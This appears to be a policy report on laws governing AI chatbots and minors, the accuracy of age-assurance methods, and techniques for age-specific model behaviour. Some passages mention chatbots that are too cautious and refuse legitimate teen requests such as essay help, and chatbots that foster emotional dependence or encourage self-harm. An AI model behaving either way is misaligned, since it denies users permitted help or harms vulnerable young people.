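Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban sets no age limit and doesn't require chatbot companies to check ages. A company that encouraged the 13-year-old's attachment to sell him a subscription might break the rule, but a regulator would have to show the harm. In November 2025, the European Parliament proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agreed, in a resolution with no legal force.

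Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required many services to protect children from harmful content. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what the chatbot generates, but it left out some that only hold private conversations. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content, and it later consulted on further limits for children. Unusually, the act requires services to assess the risks to different age groups separately. Ofcom's guidance, for example, distinguishes 6- to 9-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds.

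In Australia, industry codes registered by the online safety regulator have applied to AI companions since March 2026. They require services to prevent under-18s from accessing sexually explicit conversations and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. Services that allow such material must check users' ages first. A separate law sets Australia's minimum age for social media accounts at 16.

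China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would give parents more power than any of the American state laws do. A guardian would have to agree before a minor used an emotional companion, and could then see summaries of the child's use, block particular characters and set time limits. Providers would also have to identify likely minors who hadn't given their age, switch them to a restricted mode and give them a way to appeal. Separate guidelines from 2024 for the "minors' mode" on phones and apps divide under-18s into five age bands.

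| Rule | Status | Separates a 9-year-old from a 17-year-old? | Say for parents or minors | What the operator must know about age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force | No | None | Extra duties only for known minors |
| Adam's Law, California | Signed; main duties from July 2027 | Slightly, at 16 | Parents control defaults; minors test the interface | Every user's age, unless all get the protections |
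| S9051B, New York | Signed; in force from January 2027 | No | None | Which users are adults; the rest get the protections |
| GUARD Act, US | Through committee | No | None | That every companion user is an adult |
| AI Act, EU | Ban on exploitation in force | Only case by case | None | No specific duty |
| Online Safety Act, UK | Children's duties in force | Yes, in risk assessments | Both can complain to the service | Whether children are likely to use it; strict checks for the worst content |
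| Industry codes, Australia | In force | No | None over the content limits | Age, before showing restricted material |
| Human-like AI rules, China | Published in draft, December 2025 | Through separate guidelines | Guardians consent and control | Likely minors, even if undeclared |

The laws in this table reflect little of the UN convention's idea of a gradual handover from parent to child. Any control they give families goes mostly to parents, and minors' role is limited to testing menus and making complaints.

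### For and against a single line

A single line at 18 gives companies certainty. A developer can build two versions of a product, and a prosecutor trying to prove a violation needs to know the user's age and what the chatbot said. Services also don't have to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, as with OpenAI's single age band.

That last point is weaker in California, where the operator will already learn from a phone or app store signal whether a user is 13 to 15 or 16 to 17. The state has accepted the loss of privacy from collecting these age bands but uses them for little besides memory and parental blocking. It could give 16- and 17-year-olds control of their own time limits without asking anyone for more information.

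Much of this legislation responds to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents blame. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, cited his death in answering the technology and business groups that opposed it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly then passed the measure unanimously. A death like this is a powerful reason to keep protections against self-harm until 18, rather than relax everything at 16, and probably to keep them for adults too, but it has little bearing on whether a 17-year-old may ask a chatbot for its opinion of her essay.

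#### ITIF's critique

Ambrose (2026) made the most detailed case against such laws in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an August report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence create a clear need for regulation, but objects that legislators are copying methods from social media that cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. Ambrose advises against age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans for minors, and tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Adam's Law and the New York act each do several of the things Ambrose advises against.

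The alternative is a "child flag". A parent setting up a phone or computer could mark the user as a child, and the device would tell apps and websites. Adults would not have to do or reveal anything. Ambrose would leave time limits, privacy settings and content filters mainly to parents, because families differ.

The flag would save adults a lot of trouble, since a service that checks everyone's age to find minors will mostly be checking adults. But it protects only children whose parents use it. A child whose parents never open the settings would be treated as an adult, and may need the protections more than most. Common Sense Media's doubts about parental controls apply here too. California's rules are stricter, but they protect these children without any action by their parents.

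Ambrose's flag also wouldn't by itself distinguish a 9-year-old from a 17-year-old, so any difference in treatment would have to come from the parents' settings. That works if parents loosen the controls as their child matures, but a 17-year-old whose father refuses has no way to appeal.

#### Supporters' replies

Supporters mostly answer that the barred features are dangerous in themselves. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for the New York bill, presents simulated companionship as a hazard built into the product. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes Hochul's objection to companies offering children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend "to be their friend or more". In California, *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, called Adam's Law necessary to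 keep children safe.

On this view, minors can still use chatbots that explain algebra or contraception, and the laws remove only the pretence of a relationship. This reasonably answers the objection that the laws ban useful tools. It fits California's text fairly well, but New York's less well, because New York's list also covers opinions, praise and historical characters. It also doesn't explain why parents should control a 17-year-old's time limits.

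These laws still burden adults. Discussing the KIDS Act on Techdirt's *kosa* page, Mullin predicts that companies facing several different age standards will decide it is safest to check everyone. New York makes that outcome likely by design, since adults must go through a check to get the full product. Whether that burden is fair depends partly on how intrusive the check is and how often it fails.

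### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate speech, including speech to children. Two Supreme Court decisions support different conclusions about chatbots.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Video games are protected speech, like books and films.
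2. Minors have free-speech rights too, and a state can't create a new category of speech to ban only for them.
3. The law therefore had to pass "strict scrutiny": it had to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.
4. California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that one caused the other, and the law ignored other violent media.

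The court also doubted that the state could support parents by banning games that many parents didn't object to.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. States have long been able to keep such material from minors, so the law's burden fell on adults, who have a right to see it. The majority treated that burden as incidental and applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

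*Paxton* therefore gives states good support for keeping sexual role-play from minors and checking ages to do it, but much less for banning praise or friendly talk, which aren't obscene for anyone. If a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, those bans would probably have to meet the standard in *Brown*, and the evidence might not be strong enough. For instance, Kim and colleagues found only a correlation between anxiety and a preference for friendly chatbots.

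A state could reply that a chatbot's output isn't speech in the constitutional sense. In 2025, early in a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later settled. A state could also argue that it regulates a product's design, not the ideas in it. California's time limits fit that description. The argument is harder for New York, which calls its targets "features" but defines nine of the twelve by what the chatbot outputs.

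Parental control raises a separate problem, because the majority in *Brown* doubted that a state could require a parent's consent before a child may hear or say something. California's two-hour limit, which only a parent can lift, comes close to such a requirement for a 17-year-old who wants to keep talking. But lower courts may be becoming more receptive to these rules. An article on Techdirt's *netchoice* page reports, with strong disapproval, that the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled in Ohio's favour in June 2026 over a law restricting minors' use of social media, and presents the ruling as a sign that *Paxton*'s influence is spreading beyond pornography.

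No court appears to have ruled on Adam's Law or S9051B, neither of which has taken effect. The nearest case in New York concerns a different law, which will require websites to show warning messages. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued the state over that law on 13 November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argues that the state is forcing services to act as its mouthpieces. A ruling for NetChoice could encourage a challenge to the notices that chatbot laws require, although "you are talking to an AI" is a plain fact and easier to defend than a disputed health warning.

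The California and New York laws are both written so that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stay in force. A court could therefore strike down New York's ban on flattery and leave its ban on sexual content in place.

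## How services estimate a user's age, and how often they are wrong

Written rules for minors protect only the users whom a service recognises as minors. Age assurance can go wrong in two ways. It can treat a minor as an adult (a missed minor), so that a 14-year-old gets a full diet plan, or treat an adult as a minor (a misclassified adult), so that a 40-year-old doesn't get one until he proves his age.

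Services can ask for a birth date, check a document, estimate age from a face, infer it from behaviour, or rely on a signal from a phone or app store. Many services combine these methods, using a simple check for everybody and a stricter one for doubtful cases.

### Asking for a birth date

Self-declaration takes a few seconds, but users can enter a false date of birth. In 2022 Ofcom found that about a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had a profile age of 18 or over. Many of them probably hadn't meant to pose as adults. A child who claims to be 13 at the age of 8, to meet a service's minimum age, will have a profile age of 18 at 13.

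The rate of false ages may differ for chatbots, but users who lie probably still tend to overstate their age, since few adults have a reason to claim to be younger. A user's claim to be 15 is therefore probably true, and is much stronger evidence of age than a claim to be 25.

### Checking a document

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date and compares the selfie with the document photo. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the check gives their exact age. No other method here can reliably distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who will turn 18 tomorrow.

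Checking an identity document also reveals the most about a user. A licence shows a name, a face and often an address, when the service only needs to know whether the user is over 18. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Many of the users had sent the documents to appeal against a decision about their age.

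The main error affects adults who have no suitable document. About 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures cited in Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. If a service has no other check, it will misclassify adults without papers as minors, along with adults who have a passport but won't send it to a chatbot company's contractor.

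### Estimating age from a face

Face estimation software is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, then estimates the age of a new face. It doesn't need to identify the person, and the service can delete the photograph straight away. Some versions never send the image anywhere. The Swiss company Privately has one that runs in the user's browser, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Yoti, a British company that sells face estimation, says at least 65% of people choose this method when a service offers several.

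The US government's standards institute, NIST, runs the main public test of software that estimates age from photographs. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on about 11.5 million police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration offices and border crossings. It publishes a detailed report, which it updates as it tests new algorithms.

#### Mean error in years

The simplest measure is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the software estimates that a 15-year-old is 17, a 17-year-old is 16 and a 20-year-old is 23, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 years, and the mean absolute error is 2 years.

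The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the mean error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. In early 2026, a newer Yoti algorithm had a mean error of 1.71 years on mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30, whose ages are easier to estimate than those of most groups.

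A low mean error doesn't guarantee that few minors will pass an age check. Suppose one algorithm estimates every 17-year-old's age as 19, while another estimates 17 for four out of five of them and 27 for the rest. Both have a mean error of 2 years. If a service admits anyone estimated to be 25 or over, it will admit no 17-year-olds using the first algorithm and one in five using the second.

#### The Challenge 25 test

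Because age estimates are often off by a few years, services add a safety margin. Many British shops do the same with alcohol, asking for identification from anyone who looks under 25 even though the legal age is 18. In NIST's "Challenge 25" test, the software accepts people it estimates to be 25 or over, and the rest need another check.

A false positive here is someone under the legal age whom the software estimates to be 25 or over. This is a missed minor in this report's terms. A false negative is an adult whom the software estimates to be under 25. That adult isn't yet misclassified, because they can still prove their age with a document.

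The newest result comes from Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In NIST's results of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, at 1.7%, with a margin of about one percentage point. NIST's headline rate in this test is for 17-year-olds, who are the hardest minors to catch. The August 2025 tables are older but show how much depends on the software, the minor's age and the size of the margin:

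| Algorithm | 14-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 28 | Adults sent for another check at 25 | Adults sent for another check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second version) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14% | 19% |
| Yoti (third version) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9% | 15% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 25% | 52% | 26% | 5% | 11% |

Half of the algorithms accepted more than 7.8% of 17-year-olds. A company's statement that it uses "NIST-tested" software is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because every algorithm in the table was tested, including the weakest.

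Raising the margin from 25 to 28 cut the number of 17-year-olds missed by more than half for Idemia and by nearly three-quarters for Yoti. But each service also sent about 5 or 6 more adults in every hundred for another check.

The figures for adults make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. The youngest adults would face most of the extra checks. At a margin of 25, Idemia's algorithm would send about 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds for another check. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages, so a chatbot would send a much larger share of its adult users for another check than the share in the table.

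#### Differences by sex and region

Errors are almost always larger for female faces, and NIST doesn't know why. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a set of slides from April 2025, reports mean errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in east Africa, among people aged 14 to 30 in good photographs. NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity.

The gaps are wider in the rates at which software accepts 17-year-olds as 25 or over:

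| Algorithm, August 2025 | Girls: east Africa | Girls: east Asia | Girls: eastern Europe | Boys: east Africa | Boys: east Asia | Boys: eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoti (third version) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (second version) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Neurotechnology (second version) | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

With Yoti's algorithm, a 17-year-old girl born in east Africa was about nine times as likely to pass for 25 as a boy born there. Neurotechnology's algorithm, by contrast, did worse on boys than on girls from both east Africa and east Asia. Some of these groups are small, and the figures for east African girls could be off by 3 or 4 percentage points.

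This matters for the diet plan because eating disorders are more common among girls. A service that estimated age from faces alone would be most likely to miss the minors who most need the restriction.

The newest algorithms have narrowed the gaps. Biometric Update reported that by May 2026 Innovatrics had brought its mean error below 3.5 years for both men and women from east Africa. ROC (2026), an American vendor, gives mean errors of 2.9 years for west African women and 2.5 for west African men with the algorithm it submitted in February 2026. Those are good results, but a company advertising its product picks the groups on which it did best.

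#### The test for ages 13 to 16

NIST's "Child Online Safety" test measures how well software can tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, or a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, a task that has little to do with Challenge 25. The test imitates a chat room open only to people aged 13 to 16. A true positive is someone in that age range whom the software places in it.

"False positive" can refer to three different errors. In Challenge 25, it means a minor whom the software misses. For the 13 to 16 age band, ROC (2024) explains in a note to its results that one false positive rate counts people aged 17 to 22 whom the software takes for 13 to 16, most of whom are adults. A second rate counts children aged 8 to 12 whom the software places in the band. Anyone comparing vendors' false positive rates has to check which of these errors each vendor is counting.

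In October 2024, a Yoti algorithm had the lowest mean error in this test, at 1.88 years. It correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age band, but also placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it. The first algorithms, tested earlier that year, had mean errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. ROC's February 2026 algorithm has since ranked first on mean error, so 57% is probably no longer the best result.

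Even so, an error of nearly two years is large when the age band covers only four. Face estimation can usually tell a 13-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. A company that gave users more control at 16 would therefore need documents or confirmation from a parent.

#### From test photographs to real users

Error rates measured on photos taken in immigration offices may not hold for selfies. In NIST's tests, the October 2024 Yoti algorithm accepted 7.2% of 17-year-olds as 25 or over from immigration-office photos, but 19% from webcam pictures taken at border crossings. A teenager's phone probably takes a better picture than a border webcam, but the light in a bedroom may be worse.

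An algorithm can also give the same face different ages. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher aged 58, estimates moved by a few years from frame to frame as he smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. A service can reduce this noise by averaging the estimates from several pictures, but that won't help with people who look older than they are. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and the first six they tested overestimated his age in nearly every portrait, typically by about five years. A 16-year-old whose age is overestimated this consistently may pass for an adult every time she is checked.

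Comparing a user's photograph with an older one taken at a known age can make the estimate more accurate. In Hanaoka's slides, this reduced Idemia's mean error from 3.02 to 1.99 years. But the service then has to keep a picture of the user, and avoiding that is one of the method's main advantages.

NIST's test doesn't cover disguises or other attempts to fool the software. It also leaves out the help a real app can give, such as asking the user to move into better light. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the children's charity 5Rights asked NIST to disclose more about its photographs, so that outsiders could judge what the results mean for children in real conditions.

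Australia's government commissioned a trial of age checks before its social media ban for under-16s. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such checks, examined more than 60 products from 48 providers, partly by testing them on school pupils. In June 2025, the country's public broadcaster reported preliminary results in which face scans came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. Some 15-year-olds were judged to be in their twenties or thirties.

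The final report, published that September, was more positive, concluding that age checks could be private and effective, though no single method suited every service. Reuters reported that face estimation was broadly accurate for 92% of people aged 18 or over, and less accurate for those within two or three years of 16. The report also found that some providers were keeping more personal data than they needed because they expected regulators to ask for it, so a promise to delete selfies is worth checking.

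Regulators have so far published more about how many accounts services remove than about how often services misjudge a user's age. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts since the under-16 ban began the month before. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, which means that many of these accounts must have been second accounts, disused ones or mistakes. The regulator acknowledged that some under-16s still had accounts, but the total doesn't show how many, or how many people aged 16 or over lost one.

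### Inferring age from behaviour

OpenAI mainly estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. Its system uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how their use changes over time and how old the account is, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. It also uses the user's stated age, but can override it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that users get the safer version of ChatGPT when the company isn't confident about their age or lacks information.

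Google began testing a similar system in the United States in 2025, using people's searches and the videos they watch on YouTube.

Most users don't have to do anything for a service to infer their age from their activity, and inference can correct a false birth date years after someone entered it. But the signals are indirect. A maths teacher who asks about school algebra every afternoon may look like a pupil, and so may a mother who uses her own account to help her son with his homework. A 16-year-old who mostly asks about her part-time job and tax code may look like an adult. A new account has almost no history, so the system has little evidence of a minor's age when they first join.

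OpenAI's age prediction also reduces users' privacy in ways they may not notice. A face check happens once, but OpenAI's system can revise its prediction at any time, and it has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the minors. The topics someone discusses may include health, sex and religion. Users can email OpenAI to object. Where age verification is available, they can also use it to end the predictions, but this requires giving a contractor a selfie or an identity document.

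#### Appeals and complaints

When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, the account keeps working, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify their age. To verify, the adult goes to Persona, an identity-checking company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, but not the images.

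At the launch in January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But its current help page says that availability varies by account, and that a temporary fault has been showing the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it. If a new prediction has moved users out of the adult version, they can still verify at any time.

Adults have complained on Reddit and on OpenAI's own forum that ChatGPT took them for teenagers. Some were in their thirties or older, and some objected to sending a picture of their face to a company they had never heard of. These complaints show that misclassification happens, but not how often, because adults whom the system classifies correctly have no reason to post.

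The appeal also produces errors. A 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to look under 18 in a selfie, so the adults who most need the appeal may be the least likely to pass it without a document. Some 17-year-olds will also pass as adults.

#### The reported 12% error rate

OpenAI hasn't published an error rate for age prediction. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites the only figure to emerge, a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations, but its council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and the company then delayed it.

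A 12% miss rate would be a large improvement on the third of minors whose social media profiles listed an adult age, if the two figures are comparable. But the 12% means little without the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, because a system that treated everyone as a minor would miss none. The report also doesn't explain how OpenAI knew the users' true ages, which are hard to establish when some users have lied about them. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

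### Age signals from phones and app stores

Apple and Google have built tools to send the age signals that California will require from phones and app stores. Someone, ideally a parent, enters a birth date when setting up the device, and apps receive only an age range.

This arrangement is good for privacy because one company holds the birth date and the others learn only the age band. Families also enter the date only once. But every app that requests the signal learns which of its users are children, including apps with no good reason to know.

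An age signal can be accurate only if the birth date behind it is correct. If a parent sets up a daughter's phone and enters her real birth date, the age band will update as she gets older and stay correct until she changes phones. If she set up the phone herself, the signal is a self-declaration. A tablet shared by a whole family may send the father's age band while his 10-year-old is using it. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published how often its bands are wrong.

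Device makers can make the signal more reliable by checking the user's date of birth. Biometric Update reported in 2026 that Apple had introduced age checks for iPhone users in Britain, where its age filters are now on by default and an adult has to pass a check to change them. This should make signals that a user is an adult more trustworthy, but it brings back the privacy problems of checking a face or a document.

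### Why many of the flagged users are adults

A check with low error rates can still flag a great many adults, because a service usually has far more adults than minors. Suppose a chatbot has one million accounts, of which 15% belong to minors. Its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (The figures are invented.)

| | Accounts | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
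|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 150,000 | 135,000 | 15,000 missed minors |
| Adults | 850,000 | 42,500 misclassified adults | 807,500 |

The check flags 177,500 accounts, and 24% of them belong to adults. If minors hold only 5% of the accounts, the same check catches 45,000 minors and flags 47,500 adults, so 51% of the flagged accounts belong to adults. The software works as well as before, but the adult share is higher because there are fewer minors to find.

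In general, if minors are a share *m* of accounts, and the check catches a share *c* of minors and flags a share *f* of adults, then

$$\text{share of flagged accounts held by adults} = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + cm}$$

To work out how many people an age check affects, readers would need OpenAI to publish its estimate of how many users are minors as well as the check's error rate.

#### Moving the threshold

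Most systems give each user a score and flag everyone above some threshold as a minor. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also flags more adults. The number of extra adults flagged for each extra minor caught depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The next table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, positioned so that the second row matches the example.

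| Minors caught | Adults flagged | Missed minors | Misclassified adults | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9% | 30,000 | 15,800 | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 15,000 | 42,500 | 24% |
| 95% | 10% | 7,500 | 85,000 | 37% |
| 99% | 27% | 1,500 | 233,000 | 61% |

Raising the share of minors identified from 80% to 90% identifies 15,000 more minors but misclassifies about 27,000 more adults, or just under two adults for each minor. Raising it from 95% to 99% identifies only 6,000 more minors and misclassifies about 25 more adults for each one. The last few minors are hard to identify without misclassifying many adults because they behave, or look, very much like adults.

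Where to stop depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a minor does *k* times as much harm as misclassifying an adult, the service should flag a user whenever the chance that they are a minor is more than

$$\frac{1}{1 + k}$$

With *k* at 9, that means flagging anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when unsure implies that the company considers missing a minor the worse mistake, though it hasn't said how much worse.

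The harm also varies with the request. For the diet plan, *k* should be high, because a cautious answer does very little harm to a healthy 40-year-old, while the full plan could do a 14-year-old lasting damage. For facts about contraception, a sensible service gives the 16-year-old much the same answer whether it classifies her as a minor or an adult, so a mistake about her age hardly matters. A single threshold for the whole account can't reflect this difference. Better rules for minors would also make errors less harmful, since a misclassified adult loses less if the teen version is good.

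#### Adding evasion and appeals

Test results usually assume that users cooperate. If one in ten minors in the example defeats the check, and the check catches 90% of the rest, it catches 81% overall and misses 28,500 minors instead of 15,000. Evasion can nearly double the misses without changing the software's measured accuracy. Evasion may also increase as the teen version becomes more restrictive, because minors then have more to gain from leaving it.

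Appeals also change the totals. If half of the 42,500 misclassified adults appeal and 90% of those succeed, about 19,000 get the adult version back and 23,000 don't. If one in ten of the 135,000 correctly flagged minors also appeals and 5% of those succeed, another 675 minors get the adult version. On these numbers the appeal is clearly worth having, but it would look worse if the selfie check were looser or more 17-year-olds tried it.

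A single miss rate also doesn't show how old the missed minors are. If nearly all of the 15,000 are 17, most will soon be entitled to the adult version anyway. If they are spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 3,000 are 13, and some of those may be asking for a chatbot girlfriend. When age is estimated from faces, most of the missed minors are older teenagers. Yoti's algorithm accepted 17-year-olds nearly seven times as often as 14-year-olds. It is unknown whether the same is true when age is estimated from behaviour, and the reported 12% isn't broken down by age.

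## Whether one model can behave differently by age

If a company knows that a user is 14, its chatbot can give her a different answer than it would give a 40-year-old, but the developer has to build that difference in. Developers can do this in four main ways, which can be combined.

### Four ways to build it

#### An age label in the instructions

The easiest way to make one model behave differently by age is to add a line to the instructions it receives before each conversation, for example that the user is between 13 and 17. Rules for that age group usually come after this line. The model itself doesn't change, so a company can rewrite the rules whenever it likes.

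The model then has to work out what the label means for each request, and may manage this only on familiar subjects. *LUCid* (2026), a test of how well chatbots use information about a person, gave models a teen's age before making requests. The models were almost perfect on alcohol and explicit content, but did badly at keeping adult-rated films and programmes out of their recommendations.

Without a label, the model can infer a user's age only from their words. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models match texts to three possible authors: a 17-year-old boy, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Claude Fable 5 recognised the boy's answer in 33 of 36 trials. GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 each recognised it in 8 of 42 trials and DeepSeek V4 in 4, while guessing would have been right in about 14. The weaker models seemed to take formal, careful phrasing as a sign of an older writer.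 One boy's answer can't represent teenagers in general, but it shows that writing well can hide a minor's age.

#### Training on age-labelled examples

A developer can instead add the user's age group to the training prompts, as in the pooling example, so that the model learns to give an adult the full diet plan and to help a teen eat well.

OpenAI similarly built under-18 behaviour into post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model responds, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model should apply this behaviour whenever a user is known or predicted to be under 18. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

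The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole gain. OpenAI also ran these tests with the teen protections on, so the results don't show whether adults still get adult answers.

This method could fail if the examples are poorly chosen. If most of the examples labelled "teen" are dangerous requests, the model may become too cautious with any request that carries the label, such as a 16-year-old's request for help with an essay on the Holocaust. Correcting that takes more training, while editing a bad instruction takes a minute.

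#### A separate model for minors

A company could also route minors to a separate model. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* describes one for children aged 7 to 11, called KIDLlama. Stronger models drafted answers to children's questions, an AI judge criticised the drafts, and the models revised them. The researchers trained a small open model on the 22,097 answers that got full marks, then trained it further with feedback from a second AI judge. Three people compared its answers with those of a larger model, Qwen-3.6-27B, on 90 prompts. Each preferred KIDLlama's answers on 53 to 56 of the prompts.

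If minors have a separate model, developers can make it stricter without any risk of changing what adults get. But they have to maintain two models, and if the minors' model falls behind, a 15-year-old gets worse explanations of algebra as well as tighter limits. A model built for 9-year-olds would also be of little use to a 15-year-old.

ChatGPT for Teens isn't a separate model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teens' accounts.

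#### Filters

Filters can apply a stricter standard to teens without any change to the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of teen policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available model that reads a written policy and judges whether a piece of text breaks it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
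- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services

Any developer can use these policies with any chatbot and change the standard by editing the text. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't cover everything in its internal policies.

None of the six policies directly addresses emotional dependence. If the 13-year-old's chatbot stopped playing his girlfriend but told him every night that it had missed him, its messages might still pass all six. Everyone.ai's own policy on exclusivity and overreliance would fit this case better.

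A filter that only blocks answers can keep a starvation diet from reaching the 14-year-old, but it also leaves her without help she may still need. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that rewrites unsafe answers and bare refusals as guidance suitable for a teenager. The rewriting step could misjudge her too, because it relies on the same few messages.

*SaplingGuard* (2026) gives the filter a profile of the user, because two teens can have similar conversations and still differ in age, emotional state and family circumstances. A profile might help the filter recognise that a girl asking for a diet is recovering from an eating disorder, but somebody would have to store information about her mental health and her home.

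### The first benchmarks for minors

Early tests mostly measured whether a model would refuse unsuitable requests. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) developed one such test, *MinorBench*, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency after studying how middle-school pupils used and misused a chatbot. They ran its 299 prompts on six models with different instructions. How reliably the models refused varied widely.

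The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed had criticised flat refusals. They praised an answer to a teenager considering having a baby because it spelled out what raising a child costs, and one called it "a little reality check". A test that only counts refusals can't detect an answer like that.

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also scored helpfulness. It tested 47 models on 1,283 prompts and rated the answers on six qualities, including safety, emotional support and suitability for the user's age. More interactive models tended to be less age-appropriate (correlation −0.48). The top scorer was a small version of Llama 2, from 2023. Average scores for the 0–6 and 13–18 age groups were nearly the same (4.03 and 4.12 out of 5).

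The models in both studies are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. SproutBench's method is also unclear, because the paper attributes the scoring to an AI model in one place and to child psychologists in another. Its correlation is still a useful warning that making a chatbot livelier for teenagers could make it less suitable for them.

### What changes when a model learns that the user is a child

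KIDBench, the benchmark in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tests directly whether one model can adapt. The researchers wrote 500 base prompts that a child aged 7 to 11 might plausibly type, 50 in each of ten categories such as bullying, self-harm and online privacy. They based them on questions that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online. Thirteen models answered each prompt in three conditions:

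| Condition | How the model could tell | Average gain over no cue |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | It couldn't | – |
| Implied child | The prompt mentioned, say, a school friend's drawing | 0.89 |
| Stated age | An instruction said the user was a child aged 7 to 11 | 1.67 |

An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. The thirteen models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when they had no cue about the user's age. When the age was stated, all of them scored above 3.8, and Qwen-3.6-27B scored highest, at 4.98.

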